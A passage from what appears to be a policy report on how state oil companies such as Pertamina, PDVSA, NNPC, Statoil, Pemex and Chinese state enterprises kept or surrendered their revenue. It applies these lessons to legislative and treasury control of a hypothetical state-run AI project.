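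A 1971 law put three senior economic officials in charge of supervising Pertamina, but Ibnu told them little. In 1972, after Indonesia had promised the International Monetary Fund to limit its foreign borrowing, the government required state companies to get approval for loans lasting between one and 15 years. Ibnu switched to loans of less than a year, which he had to keep replacing with new ones because he was spending the money on projects that would take many years to pay off.

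In early 1975 banks became more cautious, and Pertamina failed to repay a $40 million loan on time. It had run out of cash even though oil prices had roughly quadrupled little more than a year earlier. The government stepped in that March, and the central bank took over the payments. Officials eventually put Pertamina's debts at more than $10 billion, nearly a third of Indonesia's annual output.

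The government had already taken on the debts when it gave parliament an explanation on 25 June 1975. *PERTAMINA Crisis (1975)* (2015) reports that the government said Pertamina had broken its governing law and other regulations, partly by undertaking huge construction projects. Suharto dismissed Ibnu the following year. The government also cancelled or renegotiated many of Pertamina's contracts and made the foreign oil companies pay their taxes directly to the state.

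People often blame corruption for the crisis. *The failure of Indonesia’s state oil monopoly* argues that overexpansion, inefficiency and easy credit from foreign banks also contributed. This seems right, because even an honest manager with the same access to credit could have built too many steel mills. In 1983 Indonesia's finance minister, Ali Wardhana, called the crisis "an important lesson in the need for comprehensive debt monitoring procedures", according to AICC (2021), a US–Indonesian business association.

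Monitoring Pertamina's debt did not solve its other problems. In 2025 prosecutors estimated that corruption and mismanagement at the company had cost the state about $11.9 billion between 2018 and 2023, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pertamina’s governance crisis and the lingering ghost of corruption* (2025).

### PDVSA's refineries abroad

Before Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) was much better run than Pertamina. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 but kept most of the managers and engineers who had worked for companies such as Exxon and Shell. PDVSA saved part of its income for investment, but in 1982 the government, short of foreign currency, took control of more than $5 billion the company held abroad.

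PDVSA's managers learned that a government could easily take cash. From 1983 they bought stakes in foreign refineries, starting in West Germany. They bought half of Citgo, an American refiner, in 1986 and the other half in 1990. This made commercial sense because much of PDVSA's oil was heavy and needed specially equipped refineries. Foreign refineries were also harder for the government to seize or tax.

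Critics such as Bernard Mommer, an oil economist who later served in Chávez's government, argued that PDVSA sold oil to these refineries too cheaply. This would have moved profit from Venezuela, which taxed oil profits at about two thirds, to countries where the rate was nearer one third. The table shows the effect for a barrel that costs $8 to produce and has a market price of $20.

| Per barrel | Company charges its refinery $20 | Company charges its refinery $17 |
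|---|---|---|
| Profit at home before tax | $12 | $9 |
| Tax at home | $8 | $6 |
| Profit left at home | $4 | $3 |
| Extra profit abroad after tax | None | $2 |
| Total the company keeps | $4 | $5 |

When the company cuts the price by $3, it gains $1, the foreign government gains $1 and the home treasury loses $2. Venezuela once limited this by taxing oil exports on a value the government set, but it phased that system out between 1993 and 1996.

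Mommer calculated that PDVSA paid the state 71 cents of every dollar of revenue in 1981 and 39 cents in 2000. Costs rose and Venezuela lowered taxes on some new projects, so his figures don't show how much profit PDVSA shifted abroad. PDVSA's defenders could point out that Venezuela's oil production roughly doubled between 1985 and 1998.

PDVSA also made it harder for later governments to change policy. In some 1990s contracts, it promised to compensate its foreign partners if the state treated them worse, for example by imposing a special tax. If the legislature imposed such a tax, the state's own oil company could have to reimburse the partners for part of it. Moses's bond covenants, which were promises to lenders, had a similar effect.

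### What Nigeria's oil company kept

The Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC) sold the state's oil and deducted fuel subsidies, pipeline repairs and other costs from the proceeds. It paid the rest into the Federation Account, which Nigeria's federal, state and local governments share.

In September 2013 Nigeria's central bank governor, Lamido Sanusi, told President Goodluck Jonathan that the national oil company, NNPC, had failed to pass on $49.8 billion over 19 months. After officials compared their records, Sanusi reduced the figure to about $12 billion. In February 2014 he told a Senate committee that $20 billion was missing. Jonathan suspended him that month.

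The accounting firm PwC later found that oil sales in the period totalled $69.3 billion, of which $50.8 billion had reached the Federation Account. NNPC attributed most of the difference to subsidies and costs, but PwC concluded that NNPC should repay at least $1.48 billion and said that the law had given it a "blank cheque". Sanusi may have overstated the loss, but his estimates ranged from $12 billion to $50 billion, which shows how little outsiders, even the head of the central bank, knew about NNPC's finances.

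Nigeria tried to settle how much money NNPC could keep with the Petroleum Industry Act of 2021, which also turned it into a commercial company. Under production-sharing contracts, private companies pump the oil and divide the profit with the state. Of every $100 of the state's profit, NNPC could keep $30 as a management fee and put another $30 into a fund for exploring new areas. That left $40 for the Federation Account. NNPC could also keep 20% of its own profits.

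These rules gave NNPC a legal right to much of the money it had previously kept by deducting costs. According to a World Bank report described by Energy in Africa, NNPC paid the Federation Account 424 billion naira (about $283 million) under these contracts between January and August 2025 and allocated no interim dividend.

President Bola Tinubu ended the arrangement by executive order on 13 February 2026. He abolished the management fee and the exploration deduction, and told producers to pay the state's share directly into the Federation Account. State House's *President Tinubu Signs Executive Order for Direct Remittance of Oil and Gas* (2026) said the deductions under the 2021 Act had diverted more than two thirds of what the account could have received.

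Olaoluwa reported in *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu's direct revenue remittance order* that the three levels of government received record payments, while NNPC ran short of cash and stopped sending staff abroad for training. According to Vanguard, the oil workers' union had warned that the order could destabilise the company. Anthony-Uko and Izuora (2026) reported in *Experts Seek Frontier Exploration Fund Replacement As Lake Chad, Kolmani Slow* that by June exploration had slowed in the Lake Chad and Kolmani areas, and energy experts wanted a new fund to pay for it.

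The order has not ended the argument about who owes what. NNPC said it had paid 19.5 trillion naira into the Federation Account between April 2025 and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). But Mojeed (2026) reported in October, in *NNPC’s Federation receivables fall to ₦11.2 trillion after energy security costs offset*, that NNPC's accounts also show 11.2 trillion naira that the company says the federation owes it.

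Tinubu issued an order changing what NNPC could keep, without asking the National Assembly to amend the 2021 Act. According to Odude, his supporters say the constitution already required NNPC to hand over the money, while critics say a president cannot set aside an act of the legislature. Trust Radio calls the order unconstitutional in a commentary but doubts that anyone will challenge it, because the states are receiving more money and the Assembly is close to the president. The statute that let NNPC keep its earnings therefore gave the company little protection from a president willing to override it.

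### Norway divides Statoil's income

Norway acted before its oil company got into trouble. In 1972, parliament voted to create Statoil, now called Equinor. By the early 1980s, forecasts suggested that the company might control a third of the government's revenue by about 2000. Krogh writes in *Curbing the cash flow* that the Conservative Party warned that Statoil could become a "state within the state" and might waste money simply because it had so much.

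After the Conservatives took office in 1981, energy ministry officials supported the new government's plans to restructure Statoil. The company had repeatedly bypassed these officials, winning political approval before ministers considered their advice. A commission led by the Supreme Court judge Jens Christian Mellbye recommended sending much of Statoil's income directly to the treasury. The Labour Party had opposed the reform, but in March 1984 it offered to negotiate, and the parties agreed on a compromise after four meetings in two weeks. Parliament approved the compromise unanimously on 8 June, and it took effect in January 1985.

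The reform divided Statoil's stakes in oil fields between the company and the state. Statoil had held 85% of the Gullfaks field. It kept 12%, and the state took 73%, along with the same share of the field's income and costs. Across all fields, about half of Statoil's interests moved to the state, according to Petoro, which now manages the state's share. Parliament also changed the voting rules in some fields so that Statoil could no longer make or block decisions by itself.

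At first the reform left Statoil with more cash, because Gullfaks was still under construction. For every 10 billion kroner of investment the field needed, Statoil's share fell from 8.5 billion to 1.2 billion, and the state owed the 7.3 billion difference. The compromise also let Statoil keep its whole stake in Statfjord, its most profitable field. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, the government was paying for several expensive developments while Statoil still had a cheap source of income. Krogh says the reform took many years to have the financial effect its supporters wanted.

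Norway's approach eventually worked. In 2025 the state's direct share of the oil and gas fields brought in 324.2 billion kroner, while the state paid 28.7 billion in investment and 47.3 billion in operating expenses, according to Petoro. These sums pass through the state budget, so parliament votes on the investment each year.

Petoro took over management of the state's share from Statoil in 2001, when Norway sold part of Statoil to private investors. Statoil, now called Equinor, still sells the oil, but the proceeds belong to the state. Petoro does not keep the income it manages, and parliament pays its running costs through an appropriation. Norway therefore has experts who can check the oil companies' costs but have no cash reserve of their own.

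The reform reduced the money Statoil handled without tightening political control over how it ran its business. The government wanted the company to be free to act commercially, so it left Statoil's managers in charge of the remaining money.

### How much the companies pass on

*Oil and Governance* (2012), by Victor, Hults and Thurber, is the broadest study of these companies. It used a common research design for 15 case studies and found that state oil companies differ from private ones mainly because they have to serve political goals as well as make money. The book stressed that a government needs to set clear goals and communicate them consistently. If the finance ministry asks for cash, the energy ministry for more oil and the president for jobs, the company's managers can choose which instruction to follow.

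A company may also do badly because politicians control it too much. Thurber says in *Book examines state-owned oil firms, prices and pollution* (2012) that oil-rich governments often use their companies to stay in power, at the expense of efficiency. Not every country can copy Norway's arrangement of dividing control of the oil sector among several bodies. A separate 2011 study by Thurber, Hults and Heller found that this division worked better in countries with capable institutions. If the regulator is weak, the company may simply get around it.

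Heller and Mihalyi found that in 2013, when oil prices were high, the median company passed on 23% of its gross revenue to government in taxes, royalties, dividends and other payments. The figure fell to 17% in 2015, after prices collapsed. Companies ranged from less than 5% at Thailand's PTT to more than 90% at Chad's company.

A low percentage does not prove that a company is hoarding money, because its costs may be high. Between 2011 and 2014, companies that ran large oil fields passed on about $38 a barrel to their governments, while those that left large fields to private producers passed on about $68.

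The change in the companies' payments to governments over time is better evidence of weak control. When revenue rose between 2011 and 2014, the payments stayed roughly flat and the companies spent most of the extra money. When prices fell, the payments dropped faster than revenue. Some of the extra spending may have paid off later, but governments had not chosen it through their normal budgets.

Private shareholders seem to make a company more likely to pay dividends. In 2013, 11 of the 12 partly listed companies paid the state a dividend, compared with 31% of the others. But the listed companies transferred a smaller share of their revenue to the state overall, a median of 17% compared with 25%. Selling shares may therefore impose commercial discipline without giving the treasury more money.

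All these figures leave out companies that publish too little. Only 20 of the 71 reported enough for NRGI to fill in its ten most important measures. NRGI's *National Oil Company Database Data Update Summary* (2025) had 2024 figures from eight companies, partly because NRGI stopped collecting reports in April 2025.

A payment of 23% of revenue would cost the earlier AI project, with its $68 billion in sales, $15.6 billion. That would take almost all of its $17 billion surplus, leaving little for new computers. A legislature that wanted a share of the project's success without stopping its investment would do better to take a percentage of profit, but it would then need to know the project's true costs.

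### Pemex and the case for keeping the money

Oil companies defend keeping their earnings on the grounds that fields decline without constant investment. Their best example is Mexico's Pemex, whose revenue once paid for about a third of the government's budget, according to NRGI's *State owned still struggling*. In 2013 Pemex made about 695 billion pesos before tax but owed about 865 billion in taxes and duties, leaving it with a loss of 170 billion.

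Mexico's finance ministry and congress also controlled Pemex's yearly budget. Victor and colleagues titled their chapter on the company "Handcuffed". Because the treasury took its cash, Pemex had to borrow to develop new fields. From the late 1990s it financed much of its investment through a scheme that kept the debt out of the government's normal accounts until the projects were finished. Mexico ended the scheme in 2009 and recognised the debt. Close control of Pemex's budget therefore led to off-budget borrowing, this time with the government's approval.

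Mexico's oil production peaked in 2004 and then fell by about half over the next two decades. By 2023 Pemex owed lenders more than $100 billion. Its liabilities exceeded its assets, which would usually make a private company insolvent. The government had taken much of Pemex's income but had to start giving money back, including a $4.2 billion rescue in 2016.

Taxes explain only part of Pemex's troubles. Mexico's largest field was running down and would have produced less under any tax system. Pemex has also suffered from fuel theft, corruption and overstaffing. If the government had let the company keep more money, Pemex would probably have wasted some of it. But its case still shows how a treasury can weaken a company by setting its share without considering what the company needs to keep producing.

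### Hidden costs and scarce experts in an AI project

A finance ministry would find it at least as hard to judge an AI project's costs as an oil company's. An auditor could confirm that the project had spent $10 billion on research computing, but would struggle to judge how many of the experiments run with it were necessary. If the project had to hand over half its surplus, each extra $1 billion it spent on experiments would cost the treasury $500 million.

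The project could also shift profit through a foreign subsidiary, as critics accused PDVSA of doing. A tax inspector can check oil sales against a published market price and see that $17 is too low for a $20 barrel. But if the project licensed an unreleased AI model to its own subsidiary for $100 million, the inspector would have little to compare that figure with, because an unreleased model has no market price.

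Experts would also be scarce, because few people have trained a frontier model and most of those the government could hire would come from the project or its private competitors. They would want salaries that a ministry rarely pays, and many would expect to return to the industry. A legislature could copy Petoro by paying for a separate group of specialists with access to the project's records and no share in its income. It could also have customers pay the treasury directly, as Nigeria now requires of oil producers, so that the project no longer received the money first.

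An oil company differs from an AI project mainly in having a deposit in the ground. A legislature can dismiss the managers, close the company for a year or hire someone else, and most of the oil will still be there. In 2015 PDVSA reported the largest reserves of any company in NRGI's database, and the oil stayed in place when the company later defaulted on its debts. An AI model loses much of its value in a year, and its researchers can leave for a competitor, so the managers of an AI project could warn more credibly that any interference would destroy what the public had paid for.

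An AGI project's managers would also be less secure, because without a lasting deposit they could not borrow against 30 years of future production. Oil wealth has become less certain as well. NRGI's *Riskier Bets, Smaller Pockets* (2023) projected that national oil companies would invest $1.8 trillion in new production over ten years and that about $425 billion of it might not break even. But oil companies will have decades to adapt to falling demand, and an AI developer will not.

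Norway's solution would also work differently for an AI project, because the state would take on a share of costs that kept rising. In the middle case of the earlier example, the project had a $17 billion surplus but needed $70 billion of investment. If the state took a 73% share, as it did at Gullfaks, it would have to provide about $39 billion a year from the annual budget. The legislature would therefore regain its vote on most of the project's investment, but the treasury would earn nothing until sales caught up.

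## How Chávez moved Venezuela's oil money out of the budget

Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's president from 1999 until his death in 2013, ended the autonomy that managers of the state oil company, PDVSA, had built up. Chávez, rather than the legislature, then directed much of the money they had controlled, through the company's social programmes and funds outside the budget.

### The fight for PDVSA

In February 2002 Chávez appointed a new PDVSA board. Employees called the new directors unqualified and said he was tightening his control over a company that valued its independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Disrupts Oil Flow in Venezuela*. Their protest grew into a national strike in April, followed by a coup that removed Chávez from power for about two days.

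On 2 December business groups, unions and about 5,000 PDVSA managers and employees began a second strike, Inter Press Service reported. They demanded that Chávez resign or hold a referendum on his rule. Oil exports almost stopped, and drivers ran out of petrol. The strike faded in early February 2003, after costing the country an estimated $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

PDVSA lost about half of its 33,000 employees, with estimates ranging from 15,000 to 18,000. PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez, said that 18,000 people had abandoned their posts, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (2003). One former manager replied that he had stayed at work until Rodríguez personally fired him. The left-wing magazine International Viewpoint defended the dismissals, arguing that the strikers were trying to bring down the government.

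That defence has some merit, because an elected president has a better claim to direct a state company than its managers do. But the dismissals also removed the people most able to refuse Chávez. In *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (Fletcher, 2003), former executives warned that he wanted the company so that he could "gain control of Venezuela's economy". PDVSA then provided more than half of the government's revenue.

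A director on the new board told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Left turn*, that PDVSA "should be subordinated to the needs of the state". In practice, the president decided what those needs were.

### Social spending from the company's own cash

Chávez's best-known social programmes, the "missions", provided clinics, cheap food, schooling and later housing. PDVSA paid for many of them directly. That money never reached the treasury, so the National Assembly, Venezuela's legislature, could not appropriate it.

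In May 2004 Chávez announced a $2 billion development fund financed with oil money. He had already chosen some of the projects, including a sugar mill, a state airline and a suburban metro line, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Caracas (2004).

PDVSA's social spending peaked at $30.1 billion in 2011, according to the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela's *Exhibit D* (2016), a report the government filed with American regulators. PDVSA's figures include some payments to other funds, so adding the figures to those funds' receipts would count some money twice. In 2015 PDVSA reported $9.2 billion of social spending, including $8.2 billion it spent directly. Caracas Chronicles' *Pa' Que Cuadre Chronicles* (2016), published on a website critical of the government, noted that social spending had risen sharply while PDVSA cut its operating costs, and suggested that the December 2015 election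 explained the increase.

### The 2005 central bank law

Until 2005 PDVSA sold its export dollars to Venezuela's central bank, which paid in bolívars, the national currency. The bank kept surplus dollars as reserves. In 2004 Chávez demanded some of these reserves for government projects. The bank's directors replied that the constitution forbade it, according to Central Banking's *New Venezuelan law targets central bank reserves*.

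The government's majority in the Assembly changed the law in July 2005. The bank had to hand over $6 billion at once and estimate each year how much it needed in reserve. Any excess would go to a new National Development Fund (FONDEN). The law also let PDVSA keep enough dollars to cover its foreign costs. After paying its taxes, royalties and dividends, it had to send the rest to FONDEN, according to the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela's *Listing Memorandum* (2011), written for buyers of its bonds.

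Critics objected that the reserves were not spare money. Suppose PDVSA sold the bank $1 billion for bolívars and used them to pay wages and taxes. Those bolívars would already be circulating in Venezuela. If the bank then gave the same $1 billion to FONDEN, the government could spend it a second time, and the bank would have fewer dollars to support the currency. The bank recorded its contributions to FONDEN as an asset, even though FONDEN did not have to repay them.

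Domingo Maza Zavala, a central bank director, originally opposed the transfer, but he told American diplomats that sending dollars straight from PDVSA to FONDEN might help restrain inflation because they never became bolívars. That was true only while FONDEN spent them abroad. He also said the bank's estimate of the reserves it needed was confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the "excess" reserves were really excess. *The Central Bank* (2006), by the US Embassy in Caracas, reported his comments and projected that spending outside the budget would reach about 10% of GDP that year, on top of about 30% within it.

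In 2009 the Assembly expanded the bank's power to finance the government. The US Embassy in Caracas (2009) warned that this gave Chávez, who by then controlled the bank's board, an "immediate and unlimited source of financing".

### A fund without a vote

FONDEN was a company owned by the finance ministry, so it escaped many of the reporting rules that applied to government agencies. Chávez personally approved its projects, and a board of his closest ministers reviewed them, according to *Chavez's oil-fed fund obscures Venezuela money trail*, a September 2012 Reuters investigation by Ellsworth and Chinea. Ministries and other agencies then spent the money much as they spent appropriations, but without an Assembly vote.

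Article 314 of Venezuela's constitution forbids spending that the budget law does not provide for. Caracas Chronicles' *9,621,334,845.49 vs. 314* (2011) contrasted that rule with the roughly $9.6 billion FONDEN spent in 2010. The government could answer that the money belonged to a company and had never entered the treasury. US officials have made similar arguments about money held by third parties.

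The budget still paid for most public spending. Caracas Chronicles (2011) calculated that FONDEN and a smaller fund set up with China accounted for about 18% of the total in 2010 at the official exchange rate, or about 30% at the black-market rate. But the president could redirect this money at any time, and it paid for much of the country's construction. Ellsworth and Chinea found that FONDEN accounted for about half of public investment.

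### How a low oil price enlarged the president's share

Each year's budget assumed a price for Venezuelan oil. The 2004 budget used $18.50 a barrel, which the economist Gustavo García called a deliberate underestimate, according to LatinNews' *Budget assumptions questioned* (2003). A cautious forecast is sensible if the government saves the extra income or returns to the legislature before spending it. Venezuela had a stabilisation fund for saving oil income, but in 2011 the government told PDVSA to move the money it held there to FONDEN, and at the end of that year the fund held only about $3 million.

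Money from a levy on high oil prices, introduced in 2008, also went into FONDEN. Chávez replaced the levy by decree in 2011, and from 2013 the new one applied to prices above the level assumed in the budget. The 2013 budget assumed $55 a barrel, and Venezuela's oil sold abroad for an average of $98.08. The table applies the levy to that average price.

| Part of the price | Levy rate | Levy per barrel |
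|---|---|---|
| First $55 | None | None |
| From $55 to $80 | 20% | $5.00 |
| From $80 to $98.08 | 80% | $14.46 |
| Whole barrel | | $19.46 |

PDVSA exported about 2.4 million barrels a day, or 876 million over the year. These exports earned about $38 billion more than they would have at the budget price. The levy on all those barrels would have been about $17 billion. If the budget had assumed $80 a barrel, the levy would have been about $4.4 billion smaller. A low price forecast therefore reduced the income the Assembly voted on and increased the payment to FONDEN.

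PDVSA actually paid FONDEN $10.4 billion in 2013. The law exempted some production, and PDVSA supplied about 377,000 barrels a day that year to friendly governments, which could often pay part of the price over 15 to 25 years.

Extra royalties and income tax still went to the treasury, and the president needed the Assembly's approval to spend them. But his allies controlled the Assembly for most of this period. Caracas Chronicles' *Henry's Purse Strings* (2016) described how the government wrote budgets that clearly could not last the year, expecting the Assembly to approve more money later. The low forecast also hurt state and city governments, whose share of the budget depended on a formula. Caracas Chronicles' *A surplus of half-truths* (2006) cited an analysis by the research firm Veneconomy that blamed the understated budgets on the growing share of money going to PDVSA and FONDEN accounts.

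A legislature could create the same problem by letting a state AGI project keep any revenue above a forecast. If officials forecast $40 billion of sales and the project earned $68 billion, lawmakers would have no vote on the extra $28 billion. Sales of model access are hard to predict, so it would be difficult to prove that officials had deliberately set the forecast too low. The legislature could avoid this by requiring the project to hold any excess until lawmakers had voted on it.

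### Loans repaid in oil

In 2007 China lent $4 billion and Venezuela contributed $2 billion to a joint fund for development projects. PDVSA repaid the loan by shipping oil to a Chinese state company, which paid into an account at the lending bank. The bank took its instalment and released the rest to Venezuela. Chinese state banks lent Venezuela roughly $60 billion over the following decade, mostly on similar terms.

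These loans let the president spend money from oil that PDVSA had not yet produced. When oil prices fell, PDVSA had to ship more oil to repay them, and it received no new cash for that oil. Repaying $1 billion took 10 million barrels at $100 each, but 25 million at $40.

At the end of 2015, the government's table of external debt listed $3.9 billion owed to foreign governments and their agencies and less than $1 billion owed to commercial banks, so it seems to have left out most of the Chinese debt. TVA's prepayment from Memphis was a much smaller loan of the same kind as the Chinese loans.

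### What FONDEN received and built

FONDEN had received $67.3 billion by the end of 2010, according to the 2011 bond document. The government's later report shows another $63.4 billion from PDVSA and the central bank between 2011 and 2015, for a total of about $131 billion. The same report shows allocations of $175.8 billion to projects. Other income may explain part of the $45 billion difference, and some of the allocated money may not have been spent. Caracas Chronicles' *Is MUD about to waste its chance to rein in the Bochinche* (2016) put receipts above $200 billion, but it counted from 2001, four years before FONDEN existed.

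FONDEN published its first balance sheet in August 2006, in a tabloid newspaper, according to a US cable reproduced by Scoop. The Natural Resource Governance Institute later found several financial reports for 2006 but none for 2008. The first official account of FONDEN's yearly spending became public only in August 2011, after the opposition legislator Carlos Ramos requested it from the finance minister and passed it to a blogger, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How exactly do you misplace $29,342,391,393.66?* (2011).

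Ramos found a gap of about $29 billion between FONDEN's stated total and the sum of its listed projects. The Christian Science Monitor article *Is $29 billion missing from Hugo Chavez's Fonden development fund?* said the projects added up to less than the total, while Caracas Chronicles had said they added up to more and called the gap a tabulation error. The discrepancy shows that even a legislator with the official figures could not establish what FONDEN had spent, but it does not prove theft.

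Ellsworth and Chinea visited some of the projects. A state company called Pulpaca had reported spending nearly $530 million on a newsprint factory by 2011. More than five years after Chávez first praised the company, the site consisted of a warehouse and cleared land. Billboards there listed the value of the completed work as about $43 million. An aluminium mill that had cost at least $312 million was a concrete foundation and a bare frame. In Barquisimeto, buses for a $301 million transit project had stood idle for so long that vines were growing inside them.

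FONDEN also bought securities linked to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, and bonds from friendly governments in Ecuador and Honduras. It did not disclose any losses. It spent at least $5.1 billion on joint projects with Cuba without naming them. Its own rules for agencies excluded financing for purchases of company shares, yet it spent almost $700 million on shares in a retailer and two cement makers that Chávez was nationalising.

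Some of the money reached the public. FONDEN paid for hospitals, housing and public transport, and one patient at a new hospital in Caracas told the reporters that people who accused Chávez of wasting the money were lying. The Assembly was sometimes no more careful than FONDEN. It approved another $305 million for the newsprint factory at about the time the company reported that work had stalled.

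### Why the Assembly did not stop it

The opposition helped Chávez by boycotting the legislative election of December 2005. Its main parties withdrew in the final week, saying the voting machines could reveal how people had voted. About three quarters of voters did not vote, and Chávez's supporters won all 167 seats. For the next five years the Assembly had hardly anyone willing to question a minister about FONDEN. But the boycott does not explain the central bank law, because the previous Assembly had passed it five months before the election, with opposition members present.

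Venezuela's constitution also lets three fifths of the Assembly pass an "enabling law", which allows the president to legislate by decree for a limited time. The Assembly gave Chávez this power for 18 months in 2007 and again in December 2010, after severe floods. The opposition had won 65 of the 165 seats that September, but its new members had not yet taken office. The outgoing Assembly also cut the minimum number of meetings and the time for speeches. Chávez then issued the 2011 oil levy by decree, so the new opposition members never voted on it.

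When the opposition won a majority in December 2015, it could not regain control of the money. The outgoing Assembly had already passed the 2016 budget, and that month it appointed 13 full members of the Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, used his decree powers to remove the Assembly's role in approving central bank directors. The new Assembly tried to restore that role by law, but Maduro sent the law to the Tribunal. By May 2016 his government had authorised $60.9 billion of supplementary spending. In October the Tribunal let him issue the 2017 budget without the Assembly's approval.

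The off-budget funds were only part of Chávez's and Maduro's power over public money. If the courts and the legislature had stayed independent, they could have closed FONDEN or made it publish its accounts. But by the time voters chose an Assembly that wanted to do this, the president had allies on the court. The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey* (2023) was still asking the finance ministry to publish information about funds outside the budget.

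### The case for spending it quickly

Chávez's supporters had good reason to distrust the old system. Earlier governments had wasted much of the money from the 1970s oil boom, and their ordinary budgets had left millions of people poor. The government argued that it made no sense to build up reserves "indefinitely" while Venezuelans had growing needs, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela presents central bank reform proposals*. Euromoney reported that Chávez promised to spend the reserves on trains, hospitals and schools. FONDEN could start a project without waiting for a bureaucracy that he regarded as slow and hostile.

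Poverty fell during the boom, from an estimated 49% of Venezuelans in 2002 to 28% in 2010, according to the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America. Measuring from 2002, a year of political crisis and recession, makes the improvement look larger, but a fall of this size must still have changed many lives.

The figures are better evidence for the government's decision to spend more on the poor than for its decision to avoid the budget. Poverty across Latin America fell from about 44% to 31% in the same period, including in countries whose legislatures voted on their social spending. Venezuela's gains also did not last. A survey by three Venezuelan universities classed almost half of households as poor in 2014 and nearly three quarters in 2015. The government had saved very little of the boom income, which could have protected households.

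### The revenue runs down

PDVSA reported producing 3.1 million barrels a day in 2011 and 2.8 million in 2015, and outside estimates were lower. It had lost much of its technical staff in 2003, and payments for social programmes left less money for wells and equipment. PDVSA borrowed heavily even while oil was expensive, and its financial debt grew from about $3 billion in 2006 to more than $40 billion in 2013. In 2012 alone it paid FONDEN $16 billion, so it was partly borrowing to replace money that the president had taken.

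The price collapse then cut both the president's funds and the Assembly's budget. In 2015 Venezuelan oil sold for an average of $44.65 a barrel, below the $60 assumed in the budget. PDVSA paid FONDEN less than $1 billion, and the central bank paid it nothing. After inflation, the treasury's income from oil royalties was about 80% lower than in 2011. Argus Media's *Venezuela on precipice* reports that in early 2016, with its export price below $21 a barrel, PDVSA was asking its foreign partners to finance imports it needed to export its heavy oil.

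Argus Media (2018) reported that PDVSA's average export price rose from about $50 to $73 a barrel in the year to September 2018, but falling production cancelled out the gain. PDVSA had defaulted on its bonds in 2017. American sanctions restricted its borrowing from 2017 and its oil sales from 2019, so Chávez's policies do not explain the whole collapse. But production was already falling before the sanctions began.

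A president who drained a frontier AI project of money would probably see the damage much sooner than one who drained an oil company, because neglected models lose their value faster than neglected oil wells. That might discourage a president from taking the project's money, but it would not stop him from deciding how the project spent it.

The government expected PDVSA to contribute about $10.1 billion to the 2025 budget, according to Reuters' *Venezuela’s 2025 budget set to grow nearly 11%, oil to contribute less* (2024). That was well below what the company had paid to FONDEN alone in 2012. Venezuela produced 1.17 million barrels a day in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Venezuela asks lawmakers to approve 2026 budget of $19.9 billion* (2025). The United States took control of the proceeds two months later. In May 2026 the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela (2026) announced plans to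 restructure its own bonds and PDVSA's, saying that the debt limited public investment and needed to fall substantially.

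## Profits kept by Chinese state-owned enterprises

From 1994 to 2007, China's Communist Party let the largest state-owned enterprises keep almost all their after-tax profits, but it continued to choose their leaders. Unlike Hugo Chávez at PDVSA, the Party has never had to defeat the managers before it could direct the companies' money.

### Thirteen years without a dividend

Before China's economic reforms, state enterprises handed all their profits to the government, which paid for their investment and covered their losses. Managers therefore had little reason to make money. In 1978 these profits made up more than half of the government's budget revenue. In the 1980s the government let enterprises keep part of their profits and spend some of it on bonuses. But officials had to negotiate the split with each enterprise, and the government's share fell sharply.

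A tax reform in 1994 ended these negotiations. Enterprises would pay income tax at a uniform rate and keep the rest of their profits. The government, as owner, still had a right to the after-tax profits, but decided not to collect any for an unspecified period. The exact reasons are unclear, according to the World Bank's *SOE Dividends* (2005), but officials probably wanted to give managers more independence and avoid new negotiations. There was also little to collect, since the profits of industrial state enterprises equalled only 1.8% of GDP in 1994, and many of the enterprises needed new capital.

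State enterprises' profits recovered after a harsh restructuring. In 2003 those outside finance earned 759 billion yuan, equivalent to 35% of the government's fiscal revenue. Taxpayers had helped produce those profits, because the government had taken over company schools and hospitals and much of the cost of laid-off workers. Yet the central enterprises "never turned over a penny of profit" in 13 years, according to the economist Naughton in *SASAC and Rising Corporate Power in China*.

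A parent company usually kept the money. In the 1990s many enterprises had put their best businesses into a subsidiary and sold some of its shares on a stock exchange, leaving debts and pensions with an unlisted parent that the state owned entirely. The subsidiaries paid dividends, but the parents kept the state's portion. PetroChina, for example, was paying out about 31% of its earnings in 2005. According to the World Bank, the parents used this money to restructure the rest of the group, to expand, and sometimes to speculate in property. Some parents also borrowed heavily from their subsidiaries. In a 2002 survey of 71 listed companies, the biggest shareholder owed the company, on average, a sum equal to 46% of the company's equity.

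### The bargain of 2007

The World Bank's economists argued that state enterprises should pay dividends because no outsider was checking how they invested. A steel company with record profits might build another steel mill even if the country already had too many and the money could earn more in another industry or pay for schools. The economists calculated that 4.8% of state enterprises' 2002 profits would have been enough to abolish all fees for compulsory schooling.

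They wanted the dividends to go to the finance ministry and be spent through the ordinary budget, with approval from the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that holds the state's shares in the central enterprises, wanted to collect the money itself. The ministry won the right to collect it, but the money would be spent through a separate "state capital budget" that SASAC would help draw up.

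The enterprises lobbied hard against high rates. Officials had often proposed 20%, but in September 2007 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a top rate of 10%. Only the state tobacco monopoly and 17 of SASAC's enterprises had to pay it. Another 99 paid 5%, and 32 military companies and research institutes paid nothing for three years.

The government also cut the corporate income tax from 33% to 25% in January 2008. An enterprise paying the full rate had previously kept 67 of every 100 yuan it earned before tax. Under the new rules it paid 25 yuan in tax and a tenth of the remaining 75 as a dividend, so it kept 67.5. Tax breaks complicated this calculation, but Naughton concluded that the central enterprises would have about as much money as before.

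The table gives the share of after-tax profit that central enterprises have had to hand over since then. The last column is the central government's total income from state capital, which also includes dividends and some asset sales.

| Rates from | Tobacco | Oil, power, telecoms and coal | Most competitive industries | Defence and research | Central income, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
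| 2007 | 10% | 10% | 5% | None for three years | 44 (in 2008) |
| 2011 | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 77 |
| 2012 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 97 |
| 2014 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 141 |
| 2025 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 390 |

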